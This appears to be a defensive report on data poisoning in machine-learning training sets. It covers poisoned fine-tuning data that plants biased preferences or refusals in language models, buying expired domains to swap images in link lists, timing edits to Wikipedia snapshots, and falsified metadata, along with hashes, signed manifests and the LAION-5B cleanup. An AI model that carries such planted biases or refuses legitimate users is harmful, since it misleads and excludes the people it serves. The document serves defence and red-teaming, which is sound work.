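A much simpler check might do better, because in this attack the same maths problem appears as the answer in one record and the request in another. None of the methods tested checks for such matches, although comparing hashes would find exact ones. The attacker could evade this check by rewording one copy, so a second round of testing should include reworded pairs.

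The other test filtered records by loss, which is high when a model predicts a record badly. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, describe poison that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group. They fine-tuned Llama-7B, an older open model, on 10,000 records, 1% of them poisoned, and removed the half with the highest loss. This eliminated 48% of the poison, slightly less than the 50% expected from deleting half the records at random.

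The filter removed half the dataset, and about 1% of the remaining half was still poisoned. Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the model already knew how to refuse harmful requests, so the planted refusals were easy for it to predict. A loss filter works only if the poison is unfamiliar to the model.

These refusals also do more direct harm than a stated preference. A medical chatbot built on a model whose training data was 1% poisoned refused 23% of questions from patients of the targeted ethnicity.

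### Mixing data from many sources

Because the effect depends on the poisoned share of the data, combining many sources helps a developer. A fully poisoned dataset the size of Alpaca would make up only about 5% of a mix with a million clean records. To reach the 40% share in the mixing experiment, an attacker would have to add about 670,000 poisoned records. None of these experiments used a mix of that size, so it is unclear whether 5% would have a measurable effect.

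Limiting how much of the mix comes from any one source is therefore a sensible precaution against this attack. The limit should apply to the model that wrote the answers as well as to the dataset, because datasets written by the same biased teacher amount to one source. Using several teachers doesn't help if they all have the same hidden instruction. When Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 each wrote half of the poisoned answers, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target 22% to 44% of the time, depending on the subject.

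Mixing gives less protection against attacks that depend on the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the dataset. Furukawa and Oprea found that the same number of poisoned records caused about as much leakage whether the rest of the dataset was larger or smaller. Souly and colleagues found much the same with backdoors. A developer can't assume that a larger dataset will make an attack harmless without knowing whether the attack depends on number or share.

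Testing each source before mixing would also make sense, because any poison is still at full strength. A developer could fine-tune an inexpensive model on one source at a time, then ask it about favourite people, countries, companies and religions and compare its answers with the original model's. Draganov and colleagues' training runs on the open models each took about an hour on one high-end graphics processor. Because susceptibility varies widely between models, the test would need at least two or three student models. It would still miss most backdoors, and preferences on subjects nobody thought to ask about.

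Knowing where each record came from may not be enough either. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a related method, logit-linear selection, in which the attacker picks pairs of answers from an existing preference dataset so that the selection as a whole passes on a bias. The attacker writes nothing, and every pair is genuine and its recorded origin is true, so a developer would also have to find out who selected the pairs and how.

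## Link lists, changed web pages and missing hashes

Unlike a filter, which assesses what a record contains, an integrity check tests only whether a file is the same one that somebody recorded earlier. Many image datasets need such a check because their maintainers distribute only a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that a stranger could cheaply take control of some of those addresses, and that most of the lists gave users no way to notice.

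### Why maintainers publish links

Some image datasets are published as lists of links partly because of their size. LAION-5B, a list that the German nonprofit LAION published and later withdrew and rebuilt, pointed to five billion images, which would take up several hundred terabytes. Privacy and copyright are also reasons, because a list of links doesn't copy anyone's photographs. *Theia* (2026) gives copyright and bandwidth as the reasons Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs, consists of links.

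The largest public example is CommonPool, with 12.8 billion samples, from the image project DataComp. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes CommonPool's release as a table of web addresses, texts and other metadata, with a script that downloads each image.

The list stays the same after publication, but the web changes, so two users of one list can get different datasets. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports 1.12 billion working addresses among the 1.39 billion in DataComp-1B, a filtered part of CommonPool. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a success rate of 76.1% for 372 million DataComp addresses.

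If the image at a link has been replaced, the new one downloads normally and is paired with the old caption, whereas a missing image produces an error. *Theia* describes a downloader that guards against partial files and error pages returned in place of images, but a complete, valid image of the wrong thing would pass those checks.

### Buying an expired domain

If the owner of a domain name stops paying the registration fee, anyone can register the name and decide what its addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because later users see a different picture from the one the maintainers saw. The attacker can't edit the list or its captions, but doesn't need to know when anyone will download the images, because every download from the domain after the purchase gets the attacker's version.

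The researchers measured the exposure of ten datasets by looking up every domain in them in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out names held by speculators, then ranked the rest by the number of images each dollar would buy. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

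| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
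| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but new lists can have them too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. The dataset had taken nearly a year to collect, long enough for some of the first domains to expire.

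The study's best-known estimate is that $60, at domain registration prices from July 2023, would have bought a year's control of at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

### Measuring downloads without poisoning anyone

An expired domain can do harm only if people still download the images on the list. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, the three that had hosted the most images and three chosen at random. Their server answered every image request with "not found", so users received no images, just as they would from a dead domain. The front page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner.

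The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers, so the researchers counted a download only when one internet address requested at least 90% of the listed images under their control, including some from each of the six domains. At least half of that address's requests to the domains also had to be for listed images. By this measure, the researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The true number may be higher, since this rule doesn't count anyone who splits a download between several internet addresses.

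The researchers also checked whether anyone had already used the attack by looking for domains where both the images and the owner had changed. They found one in CC3M, where a speculator answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, a sensitive similarity test detected changes to about 183 million of the 408 million images within a year of release. The researchers inspected a few thousand of the 4.2 million affected domains and found nothing malicious, but with so many left unchecked, they could have missed a small attack.

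### What the swapped images did to a model

In earlier poisoning experiments, the attacker could write the captions. Here the captions are fixed, so the attacker has to find useful ones. For example, to make a model mistake one particular picture for an apple, the attacker buys domains whose images have "apple" in their captions and replaces all those images with that picture.

Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They then trained a model that matches images to text, and it gave the false label for six of ten chosen pictures. In a second test, they used captions that LAION's own metadata marked as unsafe, and nine of ten harmless pictures then set off a filter for sexual images.

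All 20 results come from a single trained model, so the success rates are rough. The experiment also doesn't establish the smallest number of images that would work. The researchers allowed up to $1,000 for domains with suitable captions, whereas $60 is the price of controlling 0.01% of a list by buying the cheapest images, regardless of their captions. Nobody has shown that those images would support an attack.

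### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Text datasets usually contain the text itself, so their users all get the same copy. But someone first has to copy the text from a live website, and an attacker who knows when this will happen can change the site just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. Their example is Wikipedia. Its editors revert most vandalism quickly, but Wikipedia also publishes snapshots that never change, so a false edit included in a snapshot stays there even after editors revert it on the site.

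When the researchers studied English Wikipedia, it made a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order, and the whole job took nearly a day. Because the speed hardly varied, the previous run predicted the next:

expected time for an article ≈ start of this snapshot + (time the last snapshot took to reach that article)

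If the last Wikipedia snapshot run reached an article 9 hours and 20 minutes after it began, the next one should too. Wikipedia doesn't publish the time it captures each article, so the researchers inferred it from which edits a snapshot included and which it left out. Allowing for errors in both the inferred time and the prediction for the next run, they could place an edit within about an hour of the snapshot.

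An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early may be gone before it. From 18 months of edit history, the researchers estimated that about 32% of reversions take more than an hour. They then calculated the average over all articles of

(1 if the edit comes before the earliest possible snapshot time, otherwise 0) × (probability that the edit is still there at the latest possible snapshot time)

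With the best choice of timing, the result was 6.5%. This is lower than 32% because the formula uses the less favourable end of the time range for each of the two risks.

Many accounts shorten this to a claim that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. It is more useful as a success rate. An attacker who edited 100 typical articles would get about six or seven of the edits into the snapshot, and would need about 3,850 to get 250 through. The estimate has several assumptions behind it:

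- Wikipedia doesn't block the attacker or limit the number of edits. Carlini and colleagues expect that it would, so a real attack on thousands of articles would do worse.
- The attacker knows the best timing. The researchers chose it using the same data on which they calculated the result.
- The attacker tries each article once. Repeating an edit after each reversion would raise the success rate.
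- Edits marked with words such as "revert" show how long false text lasts. This leaves out false text that nobody ever noticed, so a plausible claim would probably last longer than the estimate allows.

Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison by the same calculation, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict. Language models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

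The researchers worked only from public records and made no edits, which kept false text off the site but made the figures less exact.

### Checking a hash

A hash can protect the users of a link list in four steps:

1. When the maintainers collect an image, they compute a hash of the file.
2. They publish the hash in the list, beside the address and the caption.
3. The user's software downloads the file and computes its hash in the same way.
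4. If the two hashes differ, the software discards the file.

Suppose a list includes three photographs from gardening sites. After the list is published, one site's domain expires and an attacker replaces the photograph. Another site's owner re-saves a photograph in a smaller format so the page loads faster. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Photograph | Hash in the list | What happened since | Hash on download | Result |
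|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple tree | a41f | Attacker swapped the image | 5d7e | Discarded, correctly |
| Wheelbarrow | 90c2 | Owner re-encoded the image | e813 | Discarded, a false positive |
| Garden shed | 37bb | Nothing | 37bb | Kept |

The wheelbarrow picture looks the same to a person, but its file contains different bytes. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 changes completely after any alteration to the file, so comparing two hashes doesn't show how much the picture has changed.

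Harmless changes are very common. Carlini and colleagues compared the CC3M images downloaded in 2018 with the images at the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those had a matching hash.

A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million of the images still online and leave a third of the original list. Some of the discarded images had no doubt become advertisements or placeholders, which a developer wouldn't want. But the search for attacks on CC3M had found none, so the check would have removed more than half the remaining data without catching any poison. If an attacker had spent $1,000 to buy as many images as possible, about 2,600, these would have made up roughly one in 700 of the rejected images.

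Unlike every filter in the earlier tests, the check catches effectively all swapped images even when the attacker knows exactly how it works, because the attacker can't make a different file with a given SHA-256 hash.

A perceptual hash stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, so checking against one would keep the wheelbarrow image. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. However, an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues don't regard perceptual hashing as a defence.

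For web pages, a developer could hash the extracted text instead of the whole file, so that a new menu or advertisement wouldn't cause a rejection. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) already uses such a hash to identify each page in a dataset built from German university websites, though for finding duplicates. A user would need the same version of the extraction tool to get the same hash.

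A red team can test a downloader with a list of links to images on a server it controls. After computing the hashes, the team replaces some images, re-encodes others and leaves the rest unchanged. The test should use the settings people use in practice, because hashes offer no protection if the software doesn't check them. FaceScrub and PubFig both had hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one script per dataset could check them.

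### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed the hash, but not that the file was sound to begin with. If the maintainers collected a poisoned image, every user who downloads that same image will still get a match.

A hash can therefore only detect changes made after it was computed. According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody saved the original image files for LAION-400M, so hashes added to that list afterwards can only come from later copies. If an attacker had replaced an image before its hash was computed, the replacement would pass the check.

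A hash of the image doesn't cover the rest of the record, so an attacker with access to the list could leave the image alone and change its caption. LAION published hashes of the addresses and captions for LAION-5B, but these didn't protect the images.

The user also has to trust the list, because whoever can replace it can replace the hashes too. The proposed defences assume honest maintainers and a list nobody has tampered with. To rely less on this assumption, Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of each list and its hashes, so that somebody would notice if a maintainer gave different users different versions.

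A hash can't help when there is no earlier copy to compare. If a crawler first visits a domain after an attacker has bought it, the first copy it sees is the attacker's page. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and caption only if they appear together on many websites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. The rule would also discard pictures that appear on only one legitimate site, and a pipeline would have to count the sites before removing duplicates.

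### Which repairs people made

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested adding SHA-256 hashes. Six lists now have them: CC3M, its larger successor CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also published backup hashes for datasets where they had early copies, and added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that sent about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

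The image project *DataComp* (2023) released SHA-256 hashes with CommonPool and gave poisoning as the reason. But three other large datasets released after the first version of the study, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes.

Checking images against the listed hashes is still optional. According to PyPI's *img2dataset*, the program's documentation page as of October 2026, the program computes a SHA-256 hash of every image by default but compares it with the list only if the user asks. The page recommends the comparison to anyone who wants to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good. Its example uses MD5, an older kind of hash. Researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so an attacker who supplied the original image could prepare a replacement that passes the check. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

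The conference reviewers who accepted the paper complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that it was missing from every large dataset of the past decade, and compared the attack to well-known software flaws that persist because people don't apply the fix. They also conceded that LAION-400M's maintainers had a good reason to make the hashes optional, since many users would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one.

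Government agencies have since recommended the strict version. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies in the United States, Britain and New Zealand tells maintainers to publish a hash for every file and users to discard any file that doesn't match. It also asks maintainers to download the items on their own lists again from time to time, and to remove changed items or flag them for review. For LAION-400M, that could have meant reviewing 183 million images in the first year. The guidance doesn't estimate how much data a strict check would discard.

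Maintainers can avoid the problem by hosting the images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset that does this, which also spares museums and other public institutions the cost of serving the same files to every user. Its maintainers can host the images because they believe all of them are in the public domain. Most web images are under copyright, so the maintainers of a list like LAION-400M can't do the same.

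### Proposals for Wikipedia's snapshots

Carlini and colleagues also told Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, which acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. They proposed two changes.

One defence was to copy the articles in random order over a full day. An attacker would then have to keep a false edit in place all day to be sure of success. Since editors took about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, the researchers calculated that random ordering would protect 1 − 2.5/24, or about 90%, of articles. They applied the average to every edit, although some false edits last much longer, and assumed that the attacker wouldn't restore the edit from another account.

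The other change was for Wikimedia to copy an article, hold the copy for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. In the researchers' data, editors had reverted about 50% of the bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so the delay would leave about a fifth as many bad edits in the snapshot. Neither change would stop an edit that looks correct to human readers, and both would help less in languages with few editors.

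Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots, apparently for other reasons. Its download page now lists the old exports as deprecated and describes the snapshots as monthly. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, an entry in Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, describes replacement exports built from a central table of page histories and gives reliable delivery as an aim.

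The 6.5% estimate therefore describes a process that Wikimedia is retiring. Timing an edit would be easier than before if the new system captures every article at one fixed moment, and harder if it leaves time for corrections first. A new estimate would require repeating the same measurements on the new exports, again without editing any articles.

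## False source, date, licence and label fields

An attacker can change what a model trains on by altering only the fields stored with a text or image, so that the hash of the content still matches. Pipelines use these fields to decide which records to admit, which to delete and how often to repeat the rest.

### What a false field can do

In Dolma 3, the topic labels and quality scores that the pipeline computes matter, as well as each page's web address and crawl date. The pipeline discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages within each topic, so a false topic label could keep a mediocre page in the dataset by moving it to a topic where most pages score worse. A false quality score could make the pipeline include seven copies of a planted document. In other pipelines, a developer may exempt trusted sources from slow filters, admit only records with certain licences, or use a label as the answer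 the model should learn.

The attacker has to change a field after the pipeline computes it and before the pipeline uses it. Dolma 3 computes language, topic and quality from the text, so it would overwrite a false value inserted earlier.

Training text doesn't usually include these fields, but some training methods add them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the source website's address at the top of each document for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the finished model would also work without addresses. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

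The model had learned to associate each address with a kind of text. It answered 60.9% of the questions in a common-sense test correctly when the researchers put a trivia site's address before them, compared with 53.6% when they used 4chan's address. If an attacker attached an encyclopedia's address to planted text, the model might learn to associate that address with similar text.

Replacing each site's address with a random string, the same one for every page of the site, gave the same benchmark average as the real addresses, 56.7%. The benefit therefore seems to come from grouping pages by source, and a false address puts a page in the wrong group. These experiments measured the value of correct grouping, so they don't show how many false addresses would do noticeable harm.

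### Six alterations to one record

A schema validator checks each record against a schema, a set of rules for what type of value each field holds, whether it may be blank, and which values it accepts. The schema might require a safety score between 0 and 1 and a crawl date between 2007, when Common Crawl began, and today. A record dated 31 February would fail. Validators can also check a whole batch, for instance by raising an alarm if the share of blank licences suddenly rises.

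These rules catch accidents well, but an attacker can choose a value the schema accepts. If someone altered the record of the pruning article one field at a time, all six false values in the table would pass a schema check.

| Field and alteration | Effect | Cross-field check | Recomputation from the text | Outside record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: gardening site → encyclopedia | May skip filters meant for unknown sites | Works if another field still names the true site | Works only if the text names the site | The crawl archive gives the true address |
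| Crawl date: May 2024 → May 2026 | May replace a newer copy | Works if the snapshot name is unchanged | Doesn't work | The crawl archive gives the true date |
| Language: English → Welsh | An English pipeline drops the article | Rarely works | Works | Not needed |
| Licence: all rights reserved → free to reuse | Passes a licence filter | Works if the site's other pages have the true licence | Works only if the text includes a licence notice | The site's terms, if they are accurate |
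| Label: "outdated advice" → "sound advice" | Teaches a model the wrong verdict | Doesn't work | A person has to judge the text again | The reviewer's original file |
| Safety score: 0.02 → 0.97 | The pipeline deletes a harmless article as harmful | Rarely works | Works | Not needed |

A batch check wouldn't help much against a small attack. Altering 250 records out of 10 million changes the share of any value by at most 0.0025 percentage points, far less than ordinary variation between batches.

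Recomputation works much better, even on a sample. A team that reruns the language classifier on a random 1% of the same 10 million records has a 92% chance of including at least one of 250 altered records (1 − 0.99^250). A single mismatch justifies an investigation, because the same version of the classifier with the same settings should give the same text the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines.

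Cross-field checks also take few resources, but an attacker who knows about them can change the related fields together. For example, a record with a false date stays consistent if the attacker also changes the snapshot name to match. Looking up the original capture would still expose the change. FineWeb stores the path of the archive file for each page, so a team can find the capture and compare its address and date with those in the record.

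Labels that people assigned are the hardest to check, because an informed attacker can choose false ones that an outlier detector will accept.

### The licences of 1,858 datasets

A large audit measured how often licence fields are wrong without any sign of an attack. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the terms of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections with the licences listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, where developers look for data.

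Annotators collected every licence reported for each dataset, then searched its paper and web pages for a licence that the creators had given to the data, not the accompanying code. They sorted the licences into those that allow commercial use, those that forbid it and those that allow only academic use. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest one.

The licence field was blank for 69% to 72% of the datasets, depending on the site, but many of these datasets did have a licence. On Hugging Face, the annotators found licence terms for 894 of the 1,289 datasets with a blank field.

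The published counts can also be used to score a simple licence filter, with the restricted datasets standing in for seeded records. The audit found 432 datasets whose terms rule out commercial use and 856 whose terms allow it. Suppose a company trusts one site's licence field and admits only the datasets listed there as commercial. The last column shows the result if it also admits datasets with blank fields.

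| Site | Restricted datasets admitted | Usable datasets rejected | Restricted datasets admitted if blanks also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 58 (13%) | 507 (59%) | 432 (100%) |
| Hugging Face | 122 (28%) | 680 (79%) | 339 (78%) |
| Papers with Code | 7 (2%) | 543 (63%) | 263 (61%) |

Hugging Face's licence field performed worst under the strict rule. It admitted more than a quarter of the restricted datasets and excluded most of the usable ones. The site listed 462 datasets as commercial, but the audit confirmed only 176 of them. For another 164, the annotators found no licence for the data.

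The paper reports that 66% of Hugging Face's licence entries were in the wrong category and 27% were too permissive, but both figures count blank fields as errors. Without the blanks, the 27% falls to about 16%.

Two features of the audit limit how far its rates apply elsewhere. Five collections supplied 92% of the datasets, so one person's mistake in labelling a collection could count hundreds of times. The researchers also treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. These terms were the second most common licence in the audit, and it is disputed whether they bind a developer who didn't generate the output. The classification of some of the 432 datasets as restricted, and some of the apparent errors, depend on that interpretation.

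According to Mahari and colleagues, contributors often mistook a licence on code for a licence on data. A schema check can't catch this, because the code's licence is a valid value. Comparing two sites may not catch it either, since both may list the code's licence.

The audit gives no evidence that anyone planted the errors it found. The errors still reveal a weakness, because whatever checks the sites ran left them in place. An attacker who uploaded a dataset with a false licence would look like a careless contributor.

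The journal version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), covers the same collection of more than 1,800 datasets, so it isn't independent confirmation. Blank fields are still common. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 74.7% of datasets on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence tag. That figure covers the whole site, whereas the audit covered popular fine-tuning sets, so comparing the two can't show a trend.

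A team might check whether the data comes with the text of its licence, as many licences require. However, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined datasets, models and applications labelled with one of three common permissive licences and found this text missing for more than 96% of them. A missing text is therefore not a sign of tampering, and it leaves the team with nothing to compare the label with.

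### Licences on data built from other data

Developers build new datasets and models from older datasets, and each new product gets its own licence field. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, has a permissive licence, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence. Another three have share-alike terms, which require anything derived from the data to keep the same conditions.

One possible check is to compare a product's licence with those of its sources. Jewitt and colleagues did this for 232,270 chains, each made up of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Of the remaining 87,639 chains, 37.5% lost at least one type of licence along the way. Share-alike terms reached the application in only 4.7% of the chains that began with them.

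The researchers compared labels but didn't decide whether the law required each label to carry over. They could also only trace models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

This comparison would be almost useless for detecting tampering, because it would flag more than a third of the fully licensed chains even without an attacker, and a deliberate change would not stand out among them. A team could reduce the number of unresolved cases by investigating the most widely used datasets by hand, since the top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model had a definite licence but its training data had none.

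Software can help with the comparison. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) report that their prototype, which encodes almost 200 licence clauses, can solve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. However, a tool that starts from declared licences will still accept a licence that was falsely declared at the source.

Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The books' rights holders had given no permission. A licence field reading "MIT" would pass any schema check, but a person who opened a few of the books might have found copyright notices that contradicted it. A Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023.

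### Signed manifests

A digital signature can protect a field from later changes. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, describe a system from Microsoft called VAMP. Each dataset has a manifest, a small file of metadata tied to the data in four steps:

1. The creator computes hashes of the data and any labels.
2. The creator puts the hashes in the manifest, together with metadata such as a copyright notice and the location of the master copy.
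3. The creator signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the creator holds.
4. Before training, the user checks the signature with the creator's public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them.

If an attacker changes the copyright notice, the signature no longer matches the manifest, and if they swap a label, the hash no longer matches. They can't repair either mismatch without the private key.

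The manifest protects only what the creator includes in it. The main fields in the paper's design don't include a crawl date, language or safety score. A team could add these to the manifest, or store each record's fields in the same file as its text so that the hash covers both.

A manifest can also point to the manifests of the source datasets. A user could then follow the licence chain back to the original terms, provided every developer along the way had created a manifest.

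Dates need extra protection because a signature's date comes from the signer's own clock, which an attacker may have set wrongly. VAMP therefore also records manifests in a public ledger that preserves the order in which they were published, though the ledger can't show when a crawler visited a page.

The design assumes that the service's own computers and the organisations that issue signing certificates are secure. Stokes and colleagues implemented the system but report no attempt to attack it.

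A valid signature identifies who vouched for a field and shows that it hasn't changed since, but the signer may have been wrong or dishonest. If the contributors in the licence audit had signed their entries, the wrong licences would have valid signatures.

### A photograph with a false date

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, describes an attack on a date field. The report covers images, audio and video that people view online, but the same weakness affects training data.

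In the scenario, a camera stores the date and time with a genuine photograph but doesn't sign them. An attacker changes the date so that an old disaster seems to be happening now. A verification tool that displays unsigned metadata would show the false date. A stricter tool, which accepts only signed metadata or a watermark that leads to it, would show no date. The scenario illustrates how the tools should behave, and the researchers don't report how often such an attack succeeds.

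A training pipeline could follow the stricter rule by treating every unsigned date as unknown, but for web text it would probably lose almost all the dates. Young and colleagues note that C2PA, the main standard for signed media metadata, applies to text only in limited cases, such as PDFs and Office documents.

Signed metadata can also be false from the start. In another scenario, an attacker uses a stolen certificate to sign an AI-generated image as a camera photograph. The claim passes verification until someone reports the theft and the verification tool stops trusting the certificate. The researchers also warn that ordinary offline cameras can't provide high-confidence results, because whoever controls the device may be able to tamper with the signing. They recommend secure hardware inside the device.

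### The agencies' advice on metadata

The joint guidance that recommends file hashes for link lists, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), came out in May of that year and also covers metadata. It warns that missing or maliciously altered metadata can put an AI system at risk. Its advice includes several measures against this:

- Keep a signed ledger of where the data came from and every change to it, in which nobody can edit or delete earlier entries.
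- Sign the original data, and have each person who changes it sign the new version.
- Check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run if the check fails.
- Check that the metadata is complete and consistent before training.
- Fill in missing metadata from reference data and trusted third parties.

The ledger would be particularly useful after someone discovers a false field, because the team could see who changed it and find everything else that person changed.

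The advice on validation is weaker, because a completeness check would have flagged the blank fields in the licence audit but not the incorrect licences. Filling in the blanks could make matters worse, since a false value is harder to notice than a missing one. If a company had copied the "commercial" labels from Hugging Face's listings, only 38% of those entries would have matched the audit.

The guidance is for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors and US federal agencies. It gives no error rates for these measures, but it recommends that dataset curators and model developers provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. A red team could produce that evidence for metadata by making the six alterations in a test copy and reporting a miss rate for each field. It should run the test once with a single field changed and again with every related field changed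 to match.

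## How a finding changes a pipeline, and the rebuilding of LAION-5B

After a bad record is found, someone has to work out why the pipeline let it through, change the pipeline, and deal with the copies of the data that people already use. LAION had to do this in public for its image dataset LAION-5B. In December 2023, Stanford University researchers reported that the dataset contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION withdrew it and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

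### The filter LAION-5B already had

When it withdrew the dataset, LAION (2023) pointed out that it had filtered for illegal images before release. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, describes the method, which relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text:

1. CLIP compared each image with a list of category words, some of them sexual.
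2. If the two best matches were both sexual, the image got the tag "NSFW" (not safe for work). If only one was, it got the tag "unsure".
3. Among images with either tag, the software deleted those whose captions had words related to children.
4. It then used CLIP to compare the images themselves with such words, and deleted close matches.

The other images stayed in the dataset, with their tags. If CLIP failed to recognise an image as sexual, the software never checked the caption for words about children. The two-stage biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

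Schuhmann checked 3,456 samples by hand. The NSFW tag caught four sexual images, missed eight, and wrongly flagged 73 harmless ones. He concluded that sexual images were too rare for the misses to matter. Twelve sexual images are too few to estimate the miss rate reliably, and some of the eight may have had the "unsure" tag, which would have sent them on to the next step. Even so, the result was a reason for concern about the filter, which LAION would soon apply to billions of images.

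Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained a new classifier to detect sexual content in LAION-5B. In a test, a version they later replaced caught 96.45% of the sexual images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the others. They used the classifier only to tag images, and still relied on CLIP to remove illegal ones.

The published steps don't include checking images against the hashes of known abuse images that child-protection organisations already held. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), one of LAION's engineers wrote in 2021 that there was "no guarantee" the filter had removed everything. A user reported a suspicious caption in August 2022, and an engineer replied seven months later.

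### How the auditors found the links

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several kinds of matching. His team at the Stanford Internet Observatory could not lawfully view the images, so it worked with organisations that could check them. He explained the steps in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

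1. The team selected the links most likely to lead to abuse material, partly from LAION's own tags.
2. It sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images.
3. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which may view such material, checked the matches.
4. The team used the confirmed matches to find similar entries in the dataset, and sent those to PhotoDNA too.
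5. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, scored images that PhotoDNA did not recognise. C3P checked the ones with the highest scores.
6. The team also compared the cryptographic hashes in the dataset's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

C3P's checks kept errors from spreading. If PhotoDNA had wrongly matched a harmless photograph, the similarity search would have returned more harmless photographs like it. The first sample of links produced no matches, so an audit that stopped there would have missed the later ones.

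The team found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links the team tried were dead and hash lists cover only known material. People who had downloaded the dataset earlier might still have the images from the dead links. Thiel told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that there were two to five times as many instances.

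### Withdrawal and rebuilding

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg a day before the report came out (LAION, 2024). Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION first. Earlier notice would have let LAION withdraw the links before the news drew attention to them. A red team should agree in advance who receives a finding and how quickly they must act.

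LAION had computed hashes of the images in early 2023 to guard against swapped pictures, so it could match the images without opening any links. Between February and April 2024, it compared its hashes with those from three organisations, including Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF).

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
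| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total reported by LAION | | 2,236 |

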